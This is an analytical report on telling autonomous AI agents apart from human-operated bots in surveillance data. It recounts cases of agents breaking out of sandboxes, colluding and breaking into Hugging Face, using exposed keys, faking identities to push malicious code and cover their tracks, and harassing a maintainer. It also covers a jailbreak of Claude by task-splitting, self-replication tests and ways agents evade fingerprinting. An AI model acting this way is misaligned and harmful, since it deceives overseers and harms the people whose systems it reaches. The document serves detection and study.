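# Telling autonomous AI agents apart from human-operated bots in surveillance data

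## What is being counted, and what "autonomous" means

During 2026, volunteers, security researchers and AI companies collected traces of AI agents acting where nobody had authorised them, including edits to neglected wikis, messages on text-sharing pages and database queries made with other people's access keys. Collected over months, these traces resemble the case reports that public health agencies use to work out whether influenza is spreading, and they raise the same questions about how many cases there are and whether the number is growing. Answering those questions requires first sorting the traces by what produced them. A trace may come from a language model that nobody steered, a language model that a criminal steered with care, or a ten-line script with no language model in it.

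Unlike an influenza virus, a suspected rogue agent usually has an operator, who may prefer to stay out of the record. The agent may also pass itself off as a person and gain from being misclassified, whereas a virus neither deceives the laboratory nor benefits from a wrong diagnosis. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) recounts how agents on a German wiki posted under an administrator's name with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike. It also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, in which an agent invented several human identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The attempt would have continued if the maintainer had taken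 the agent for an honest contributor. People can benefit from such errors too. A fraudster, for example, is less likely to be investigated if the scheme is recorded as runaway software.

### Agents, bots, operators and sightings

An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps towards a task and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. A bot is any automated account or program, with or without a language model. The distinction matters because bots are so common. The researcher reworr r, who set up bait servers with Palisade Research to catch attackers built on language models, cites security reports that bots generate nearly half of all internet traffic. Many bots scan for security flaws, and most of that scanning is fairly simple, whereas an agent can adapt to what it finds.

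An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent or bot, pays for it and can stop it. A rogue agent is an agent acting outside what its operator authorised, whether or not it has escaped the operator's control. The term implies nothing about wishes or malice. A sighting is one reported trace of suspected rogue agent activity, before anyone has classified it. Surveillance data consists of sightings collected over time to measure numbers and trends.

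### Four questions in place of one label

News reports and databases commonly call such agents "autonomous", a word that covers several different facts. The title of PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) rules out human input, while its summary describes agents as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans. These can both be true, because an agent can choose its own steps in a task that a human chose. Four questions separate these facts, and for any given sighting the answer to some of them will be "unknown".

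1. Who set the task? Usually a person or a company did, even where the agent went on to do something that nobody wanted. The traces sometimes give the task away, as when agents post messages to one another about the problem they are trying to solve.
2. Who chose the steps? It may have been a person at a keyboard, a programmer who wrote them into a script beforehand, or a language model working them out as it went. A person who approves the steps that a model proposes has chosen them too.
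3. Who pays for the computing? The bill may go to a laboratory, to a criminal with a rented account, or to a stranger whose hacked device is doing the work.
4. Who can stop it? This means ending the agent. Blocking it at one website, or unplugging one of the hundred machines it runs on, is not enough.

The first two questions determine whether activity is human-directed or undirected. It is human-directed if a person chose or approved the conduct, even if software carried it out. It is undirected if no person did, though the agent may still have an operator. The other two questions determine whether the agent is operatorless, meaning that no person still runs it, funds it or is able to stop it.

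If a fraudster tells an agent to write to a thousand pensioners in the name of their bank and leaves it unattended, the agent picks the addresses, drafts the letters and answers the replies. The activity is still human-directed because the fraudster chose the fraud, even though he chose hardly any of the steps. In a second case, a travel company asks an agent for the cheapest fare to Lisbon. A booking site blocks the agent, which then gets in with a password it found in a public file. The break-in is undirected because nobody at the company chose or approved it. In a third case, a hobbyist's agent copies itself onto several hundred hacked television boxes, and the copies carry on without an operator after the hobbyist closes his account and forgets about it.

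| | Letters to pensioners | Fare to Lisbon | Television boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the task? | The fraudster | The travel company | The hobbyist, since departed |
| Who chose the steps? | The agent, within a fraud the fraudster chose | The agent | The agent |
| Who pays? | The fraudster | The travel company | The boxes' owners, without knowing it |
| Who can stop it? | The fraudster | The travel company | Nobody |
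| Class | Human-directed | Undirected, with an operator | Undirected and operatorless |

The bottom row has two entries in the last column because direction and operation can vary independently. For example, someone could release a self-copying agent with orders to steal and then lose every means of recalling it. The theft would be human-directed, but the agent would have no operator, much like a computer worm its author can no longer recall. From here on, misattribution means recording human-directed activity as undirected, or the reverse.

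Real cases fall into the same classes. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a criminal who used a swarm of agents to attack more than 100 companies. This activity was human-directed, however much freedom the software had in the details. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case similar to the Lisbon example. According to the researcher Kenneth DeGraff, agents searched the open web for exposed API keys, the passcodes that let one program use another's data, and then used them to query a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. The statistics were public, and the keys only got the agents past restrictions on bots. If, as the researchers believe, OpenAI had allowed these agents onto the web and nobody had told them to use other people's keys, the conduct was undirected.

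Agents that escape from a laboratory's test are easy to misclassify because they are undirected but still have an operator. In the best-known case, agents under test at OpenAI got onto the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff missed the agents' collusion for weeks, and that a second breakout, also undetected, followed two days after they had cleaned up the first. But OpenAI was running the test throughout, and staff shut the agents down once they acted on the Hugging Face break-in. An operator that has not noticed an agent may still be able to stop it, so it would be wrong to classify this episode as "AI surviving on its own".

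### What had happened by October 2026

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), published on 9 October, instead distinguishes four types by which barrier failed. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, as human criminals and worms have long done. Breaking out is leaving the environment meant to contain the agent. Sourbut says both have already happened. He describes the other two, full escape from the developer's control and infiltration of an organisation from the inside, as hypothetical but perhaps near.

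An agent can do one of these things without the other. The Hugging Face agents broke out and then broke in. Scientific American reported that the agents in the AISI test never left their sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run untrusted software, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. They still went beyond the test's intended scope. The types also don't show whether a person is directing the agents, since the criminal with his swarm was breaking in too. The types are best read alongside the four questions. The two overlap most at full escape, the type most likely to leave an agent with no operator.

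Full escape may not stay hypothetical for long. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic three days after Sourbut's essay, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could install and run themselves on cheap connected devices such as off-brand television boxes. A model of nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to thirty billion parameters managed many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Such a replicator might take days to double in number, but no one could switch it off from a central point. These evaluations don't measure how many such agents exist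 outside tests, but they are a reason to keep a column for operatorless agents in the record while it is still empty.

### Who collects the sightings

Volunteers found many of the traces that became public in the autumn of 2026. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported the activity on the German wiki at the start of September. Within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had given the collective's data to his own agent and set it to look elsewhere for the same signs, such as the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to the Swarmchasers, a Discord group that soon had a list of at least 14 websites with likely agent activity. Searching for known names and phrases is quick, but it favors agents related to the swarm already found and misses any that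 write differently.

Axios noted that most of the early finds amounted to a handful of posts, and much of the material had no independent confirmation. Volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, because they could read what the agents had posted but not see who was running them. Of the four questions, a volunteer can often say something about the task and the steps, but almost nothing about who pays or who could shut the agent down. The group was still at work in mid-October, when KASU's *Swarmchaser describes hunting down rogue AI bots* (2026) took the classification for granted by describing the group's targets as AI systems that had broken free of their makers' restrictions.

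The totals also depend on what one counts. In *Researchers*, written for Reuters, Satter and Seetharaman (2026) reported at least 10 further sites and described the behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. Nolan's figure that same week was at least 12. All these figures are counts of websites, but the amount of activity on each site varies widely. A chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher had close to 30 edits, made between May and July. Text-sharing sites held more than 100 messages in which agents coordinated on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. At Vanderbilt University, a public log showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page. A count of sites would treat these finds as roughly equal, even though Vanderbilt would account for almost all of the total in a count of requests.

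Security firms, by contrast, look for attacks, and are less likely to be interested in a dozen stray edits on a school wiki. In *The Great Escape*, a study by the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) says the OpenAI-linked swarm's activity is fully traceable through public records, and compares its methods with early signs of agent-driven attacks elsewhere.

Incident databases mostly rely on secondhand accounts. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is based on press coverage and has an AI-written summary. In one sentence, the summary describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot as having "autonomously escaped". The entry does not identify who set the tasks or who could have stopped the agents. It also combines several events, so anyone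 who counts entries will count them as one.

The laboratories are much better placed to answer all four questions, since they hold the logs and pay the bills, but they also decide what to release and when. At the time of the Axios report, OpenAI had acknowledged only one of the sites the volunteers were listing, the German wiki. By late September it was publishing summaries from a continuing review of its agents' use of the internet, including 53 cases that involved images people had uploaded. A burst of such disclosures may reflect the review's timetable rather than a change in what agents are doing. Public testers like AISI can supply a denominator, which volunteers cannot. Scientific American reports that AISI's test found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, whereas the volunteers' fourteen websites came from an unknown number searched and so can't be expressed as a rate.

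### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Several writers would drop the word "rogue". Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that it implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, and that because nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents were under such a prohibition, the word excuses the company. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American much the same about the Hugging Face agents: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt that AISI had published with its results and concluded that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, asks whether it is time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people.

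The complaint about blame has substance. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, points out that OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a headline about agents going rogue leaves that decision out. But whether a person directed the conduct, by choosing or approving it, is a separate question from who has to answer for it. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without having ordered it. Recording an incident as undirected therefore does not absolve anyone of responsibility. It is less clear how the law will treat such incidents. The hacker and security expert Marc Rogers, quoted in The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*, said that the same attempts by humans would lead to "clear and vigorous prosecution".

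The loophole argument is harder to answer because it bears on the classification itself. If the instructions allowed the conduct, perhaps a person did choose it, if only through carelessness. But in AISI's test of seven models, 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the instructions alone explained the conduct, we would expect it to be spread more evenly across the models. The runs may have differed in other ways, but this pattern suggests that the model's choice of steps also mattered. Failing to forbid an action is also different from approving it. In a statement that Higgins quotes, OpenAI said that its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The company has an interest in saying so, but the statement is consistent with its not having authorised the conduct.

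Higgins goes further and suspects that OpenAI left hacking open to its agents to see whether they would try it. His evidence is that the company could have forbidden hacking and apparently did not, but an oversight would explain that just as well. If internal records showed that staff had expected break-ins at outside sites and let them go ahead, "approved" would be accurate, and those sightings would count as human-directed. Higgins also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in September. Some of these came from exercises in which testers were trying to make the models misbehave. If a tester set out to provoke the logged act, a person chose the conduct, and the entry does not belong in a count of undirected agents.

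## The human explanations to rule out: automation, scams and false flags

Testers who provoke a model aren't the only people whose activity can look like the work of an undirected agent. A programmer can create this impression by accidentally leaving a script running, and a fraudster or hacker can create it on purpose. Anyone recording a sighting as undirected therefore has to rule out five other explanations: a fixed script, an agent carrying out a person's instructions, a person typing while posing as an agent, a scam that sells fake autonomy, and a false flag, meaning an operation designed to blame someone or something else.

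### What each explanation predicts

A clue helps only if it is more likely under some of these explanations than under others. Hundreds of requests at three in the morning could come from a script, an agent directed by a criminal or an undirected agent, so they do little to distinguish between them. The table lists signs that separate the explanations better, with an undirected agent in the last row for comparison.

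| Explanation | What the traces should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The same action whatever the reply; identical or template wording; failure when a page changes | A sensible answer to something no programmer could have foreseen |
| Agent following a person's instructions | Fast, flexible work that stops at a few points and waits; targets that serve somebody's interest | Complete logs in which nobody asks for the conduct or approves it |
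| Person typing as an agent | Modest volume; gaps for sleep and work; nothing that requires a model | Long, varied output, day and night, faster than anyone could post it |
| Scam that sells pretended autonomy | Loud claims of independence; a product, a coin or an audience that benefits; no access to logs | Nobody gains, and the account avoids attention |
| False flag | Obvious clues to one culprit, all easy to copy, that clash with details harder to fake | Agreement in details that an imitator would not know about |
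| For comparison: undirected agent | Flexible steps towards an ordinary task, including conduct the operator had no use for | A message in which a person asks for the conduct or approves it |

More than one row can apply to the same trace. Scams and false flags are reasons for deceiving people, and the deceiver can use a script, use an agent that follows instructions, or post by hand. An agent can also write and start a script, which will leave mechanical-looking traces even though the decision to run it came from a language model. A person can paste in page after page of fluent text from a chatbot, so fluency alone doesn't exclude someone posting by hand.

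Repetition is also weak evidence of whether an account is an AI agent or a human-operated bot. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about a third of all messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026, were copies of viral templates. Posting copies doesn't require a language model, but agents that read and imitate one another would also produce them.

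### Mixed control: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

An agent that does most of the work and waits for a person at a few points is especially hard to recognise from outside. The best-documented example is a hacking campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used the company's model, Claude, against roughly thirty companies and government agencies and broke into a handful of them. The hackers got past Claude's safety training by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by posing as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences.

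A campaign began when a person entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and summarised its findings. It stopped there until a person had read the summary and decided whether to attack. People also decided whether Claude could use stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and which data to take at the end. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign.

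The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the operator's shortest times go with Claude's shortest and the longest with the longest, people accounted for only 3–5% of the working time in these examples. But these timings leave out the work people did beforehand to build the software that ran the campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that software the hardest part of the whole system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

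None of these percentages affects the classification. People chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so the campaign was human-directed, and it would have been even if Claude had done 99% of the work. But a defender at one of the thirty organisations could have seen the scans and the stolen data but not the approvals, some of which were probably very short. *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited in *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, gave "yes, continue" as an example of what the operators typed.

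Anthropic could see more because it held the usage logs. According to Klein, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He offered this as one small sign of where the hackers were, but it is also a sign that people were involved, since software doesn't need time off.

Outside researchers mostly accepted that the campaign had happened but questioned how independent the AI had been. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called it "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She found the 90% figure hard to believe because Claude had invented some results that people had to correct. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, complained that outsiders still didn't know how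 often humans had intervened. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that let others check an account of an attack. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately.

The day after the announcement, Anthropic also corrected "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". In its longer account, the company treats the tempo as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, but an ordinary program can easily manage it, and the hackers' own software was a program that called Claude and moved it from one phase to the next. The tempo therefore shows that people didn't carry out the steps by hand, but not who had approved them.

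Some of the doubts now look weaker. In a remark reprinted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the same way of working among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. These are again Anthropic's own findings, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no attacker behind them, which makes it hard to keep doubting that agents can do such things. Easterly's complaint is stronger, because outsiders still can't count the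 interventions from Anthropic's account.

Anthropic no longer considers the skill of an attack a reliable guide to who is behind it. Investigators used to take a skilled attack as a sign of a well-funded group, but the 2026 cases also undermined that inference. Skill doesn't show whether an agent acted autonomously either, since people in these cases still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

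### The MJ Rathbun case, before and after the operator spoke

The company that held the logs of GTG-1002's activity was willing to describe them. In most sightings, outsiders have no logs, but a case from February 2026 shows how much they can learn without them. An account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and had reserved that task for beginners. The account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

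In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh examined the evidence as it came in. It was fairly clear from the start that a language-model agent was at work. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed on 12 February that the proposed code was obviously AI-generated and that the account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji. A lobster is the mascot of OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own computer. Willison concluded that the account ran on OpenClaw and was autonomous enough to answer the code's rejection with a blog post.

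With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh then extracted a fuller record of the account's public activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is certainly good evidence that nobody was typing the posts by hand, but an operator could have sent an instruction to hit back in a few seconds without changing the pattern of activity. Shambaugh wrote in the same post that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

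Two other clues did not help. Shambaugh plotted the account's activity by time of day, but much of that activity was replies, so he thought the plot mainly showed when American users were awake. The agent commented that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the attack, but it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

Before the operator came forward, outsiders could establish that an agent had written and uploaded the post during a long unattended run. They could not know the agent's instructions, what messages it had received during the run, which company's model it was using, or whether anyone had read the post before it went up. Any claim about whether the agent or a person chose the attack was therefore a guess.

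The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reprints much of the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog often. After that, the operator mostly sent short messages such as "respond how you want" and, when the agent reported a comment, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, though one clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", evidently missing a "not".

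The statement also included the agent's "soul" document, a plain-English text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's character. In this one, the agent was described as a "scientific programming God" and instructed to have strong opinions and not let anyone bully it. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. It makes an unprompted attack easier to explain, but someone staging one could have written the same file afterwards. The agent had published its own version, which matched except for some missing lines at the end, but both versions came from accounts that the operator could control.

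Shambaugh put the probability that the agent acted without direction at 75%, and the probability of human direction at 25%: 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. Most of the evidence he lists for autonomy counts only against the last possibility. The unbroken activity, the speed and the typical AI prose make it very unlikely that a person did the writing, but the same traces would appear if the operator had asked for the attack and then left the agent to carry it out.

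The evidence on whether the operator directed the post is much weaker. The standing order to blog makes an unprompted post less surprising. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and they waited six days to come forward and published no log of the messages. Shambaugh's 75% estimate is reasonable, but it rests largely on the word of an anonymous operator with a reason to play down their part.

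If that person told the truth, the case belongs with that of the travel company's agent that broke in to find a cheap fare, as an undirected act by an agent with an operator. "Respond how you want" gives an agent wide discretion, but it isn't approval of any particular reply. But the operator left the post online after learning of the angry reaction, and kept the agent running with an instruction to "act more professional". One could fairly record the writing of the post as undirected and its continued publication as approved.

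Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the rest of us, since easy, untraceable harassment is harmful either way. He is probably right as far as potential victims are concerned, but anyone counting undirected agents needs to know how autonomous each one was, and even a victim with programming skills, public logs and the operator's own account couldn't determine that.

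### Pretended autonomy on Moltbook

A person may have hidden behind the agent MJ Rathbun. People could also pose as agents themselves on Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days, screenshots circulated of agents founding a religion or discussing how to talk without humans listening.

On 31 January the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents a person could register, so a simple loop could have created millions. Gal Nagli, who led Wiz's work, had himself registered about 500,000 of the 1.5 million, according to The Daily Wire. Without his agents, the average falls to about 59 per owner.

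The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. A person could post directly to it under an agent's name with a one-line command. The database contained the secret key of every registered agent, so an intruder could post as any of them, including the most popular. 404 Media independently reported that anyone could take over any agent on the site. Wiz also changed the text of an existing post. Moltbook closed the last of these holes in the early hours of 1 February. Neither the name on a post made before then nor its wording is reliable evidence of who wrote it.

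Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership figures support this for registration, but they don't show who wrote the posts. An owner with 88 agents is unlikely to have typed for all of them, so a high ratio is, if anything, evidence of automation. The ratio is also misleading because most of the registered agents seem to have done nothing. Li, who tried to separate prompted from unprompted posting by its timing, found posts or comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. If the number of owners stayed near 17,000, that is about three active agents each, which a person could prompt by hand.

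Some commentators went further than Wiz. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article that described even the posts written by bots as closer to puppetry than to autonomy. In the same article, Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a firm that builds agents for businesses, said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". This view treats two of the four questions from the previous section as one. People certainly created the accounts and told their agents how to behave, but an owner who tells an agent to be a witty philosopher and leaves it running has not chosen to have it announce a new religion. Some owners did ask for posts like that, and the database can't show how many. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

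A more productive approach is to ask who gained from particular posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, one showed a post that didn't exist, and he linked the other two to people who were marketing messaging apps for AI agents and stood to gain from posts about agents communicating in secret.

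An agent called Eudaemon_0 also fits the pattern, though less neatly. It campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* found that its own human user had made the app it favoured. The user may have told the agent to promote the app, or the agent may have known of it from the user's files and praised it unasked, as an agent built to be helpful might. Astral Codex Ten leaned towards the second explanation, perhaps combined with some direct control by the user.

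Profit is also an unreliable clue because people can benefit from things they had no part in. Traders made coins in honour of Moltbook's agents, and someone launched a RATHBUN coin an hour or two after the story of the attack on Shambaugh took off on Hacker News. Shambaugh thought opportunists unconnected to the operator had probably made it. A beneficiary is a much better suspect if their product existed before the post, as the messaging apps apparently did, than if it appeared after the post became famous. The same goes for crypto accounts said to control their own wallets, whose backers often hold the coins that the story makes valuable.

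### False flags and the Olympic Destroyer attack

The people who faked posts on Moltbook wanted attention, while a false flag uses similar techniques to shift blame. The best-understood example in computer security is an attack that didn't involve AI. On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, hackers knocked out the organisers' website and the stadium's Wi-Fi with destructive software that researchers named Olympic Destroyer. Within weeks, different analysts had found resemblances to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

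The best clue pointed to North Korea. When Microsoft's development tools build a Windows program, they add a small, rarely examined block of data called the Rich header, which records which versions of the tools were used. In one component of Olympic Destroyer, the Rich header exactly matched the one in an earlier data-wiping program by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to the North Korean government. Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky at first considered the header a nearly unique fingerprint.

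The analysts looked again because the methods and apparent motive of the attack on a facility in South Korea were unlike those of Lazarus. They then compared the header with the code it was supposed to describe. The header listed an old version of Microsoft's tools, while the program contained features that only a much newer version could have produced. As Kaspersky reported in March 2018, someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program and pasted it in. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over a series of attacks that included this one.

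The forgers chose a clue obscure enough to impress an expert, but anyone with a sample of the Lazarus program could copy its header. To make the rest of their software match the header, they would have had to rebuild it with the same old tools, and they didn't. Kaspersky's discovery meant the header was no longer evidence against Lazarus, but it did not by itself identify the Russians. An investigator who exposes a planted clue learns that somebody wanted to mislead them, but is otherwise no closer to knowing who was responsible.

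### Framing an AI, and pleading that "the AI did it"

Someone who wanted an autonomous AI to take the blame for a crime would have no shortage of clues to plant. Lobster emoji, an odd account name and a few paragraphs of chatbot prose cost nothing. Volunteers like the Swarmchasers search for names and phrases that OpenAI's agents are known to have used. Now that news outlets have described the finds, anyone could leave the same phrases on another wiki. A search for known phrases would pick up the imitation along with the real thing. As with the Rich header, the way to expose it would be to find something that the imitator couldn't easily match, such as the AI company's own record of what its agents did at that moment. (How much each kind of evidence costs to fake is an important part of reaching a verdict.)

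Nobody has publicly confirmed a false flag in which people carried out an attack and planted evidence to blame an autonomous AI. The impostors on Moltbook used a similar technique, but they wanted publicity or sales, and there was no crime to blame on anyone. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that GTG-1002 might have used an American company's model, even though this was likely to get them caught, because "they did want to be seen". Her hypothesis is that the hackers wanted Beijing to get the credit, which would make the attack the opposite of a false flag.

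The absence of confirmed false flags is only mildly reassuring, because a successful one is recorded as something else. Some of the world's best analysts misattributed Olympic Destroyer at first, even though they had the software itself to analyze. Someone sorting sightings often has only a dozen wiki posts to work from.

It is much easier to do something harmful and blame the software afterwards. This requires no planted evidence, and the claim is often partly true, because the software did write the text or send the request. In 2024 Air Canada tried a version of this before a tribunal in British Columbia, arguing that it was not liable for wrong information its website chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Nobody disputed what the chatbot had written, only who was liable for it. But in cases like MJ Rathbun's,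 the facts are also in doubt, because outsiders know that an agent wrote the attack but not whether anyone asked for it.

An operator who honestly claims that the software acted on its own can usually support the claim, since the messages between operator and agent should be on the operator's machine or with the company that supplies the model. MJ Rathbun's operator published a personality file and a few remembered phrases, but no message log. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could have supplied the full record. Neither fact proves guilt, as people have other reasons for keeping their logs private. But without logs the claim should change a classification only a little, because an operator who had ordered the attack would probably say the same thing. The same applies to companies, so OpenAI's statement that its agents had sent data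 out "when they shouldn't have" would be much stronger evidence if the company released the records behind it.

### Agents posing as people

AI agents have also posed as people. The agent in the AISI test invented several people to vouch for its code, and the agents on the German wiki used an administrator's name. When such a disguise works, an undirected agent is recorded as a person or not recorded at all, so the count of agents is too low.

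Signs of human writing are as easy to imitate as signs of machine writing. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote "I'm a human typing this post", and *Hit Agent*, by thinkingaides, quotes a Hacker News reader who answered that an agent could have written that too. Shambaugh had better reasons to believe a person wrote the post. It had spelling mistakes and wandered from point to point, unlike the agent's tidy posts, and it used the curly apostrophes that word processors insert, while the agent used straight ones. A model told to write carelessly could produce the spelling mistakes. The curly apostrophes are slightly better evidence, because such a model would produce them only if someone had thought of them.

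The disguise on the German wiki failed because of a similar detail. The false administrator's name looked the same on screen as the real one, but it contained a Cyrillic letter, which computers store under a different code from its Latin lookalike. A search that compared the codes would have distinguished the two accounts.

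## Establishing that a language-model agent is acting

The Cyrillic letter on the German wiki exposed a false administrator, but a person could have pasted it in as easily as an agent. To show that a language model chose an account's steps, an investigator has to rule out both a person at a keyboard and a program that follows steps its author wrote in advance. Much of the evidence, such as great speed, rules out only one of the two. Investigators look at how a visitor uses a browser, how it responds to bait on decoy servers, and what text and code it leaves behind.

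### Browser and behaviour fingerprints

A website can run a script in each visitor's browser that records the browser's settings and the visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movements, a set of details researchers call a fingerprint. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether fingerprints separate people from AI agents that browse the web. They built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and sent seven agents to it for 1,000 visits each. Five agents were commercial products, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and two were open-source programs. Fifty-six students did the same tasks three times each on their own computers. Every visitor had a private page address, so the researchers knew who had produced each record.

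The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on four-fifths of the records and tested it on the rest. It labelled each record as human or as one of the seven agents. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its answers that are right, and is 1 for a perfect result. The classifier scored 0.82 using 418 features of the browser and computer, falling short of 1 mainly because three of the agents could produce identical browser fingerprints. It scored 0.9994 using 50 features of behaviour.

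Behaviour worked so well because none of the agents did much to look human. Their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, whereas a person's pointer travels across the page. Four normally entered a whole text at once. The other three pressed keys, but less than ten milliseconds apart on average. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

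The researchers also tested the free bot-blocking tools from Cloudflare, whose services more than a fifth of websites use. These tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it had trained on the same seven agents, and the researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

The classifier's score of 0.9994 would probably not hold on the open web. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding the browser features kept it above 0.93. The classifier also cannot identify an eighth agent, because its only possible outputs are the seven agents it was trained on and "human". Its human training data came entirely from undergraduates at one university. Agents can also change their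 behaviour. When instructed to type instead of pasting in the forum task, Claude switched to pressing individual keys. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could also add pauses, typing errors and curved mouse paths.

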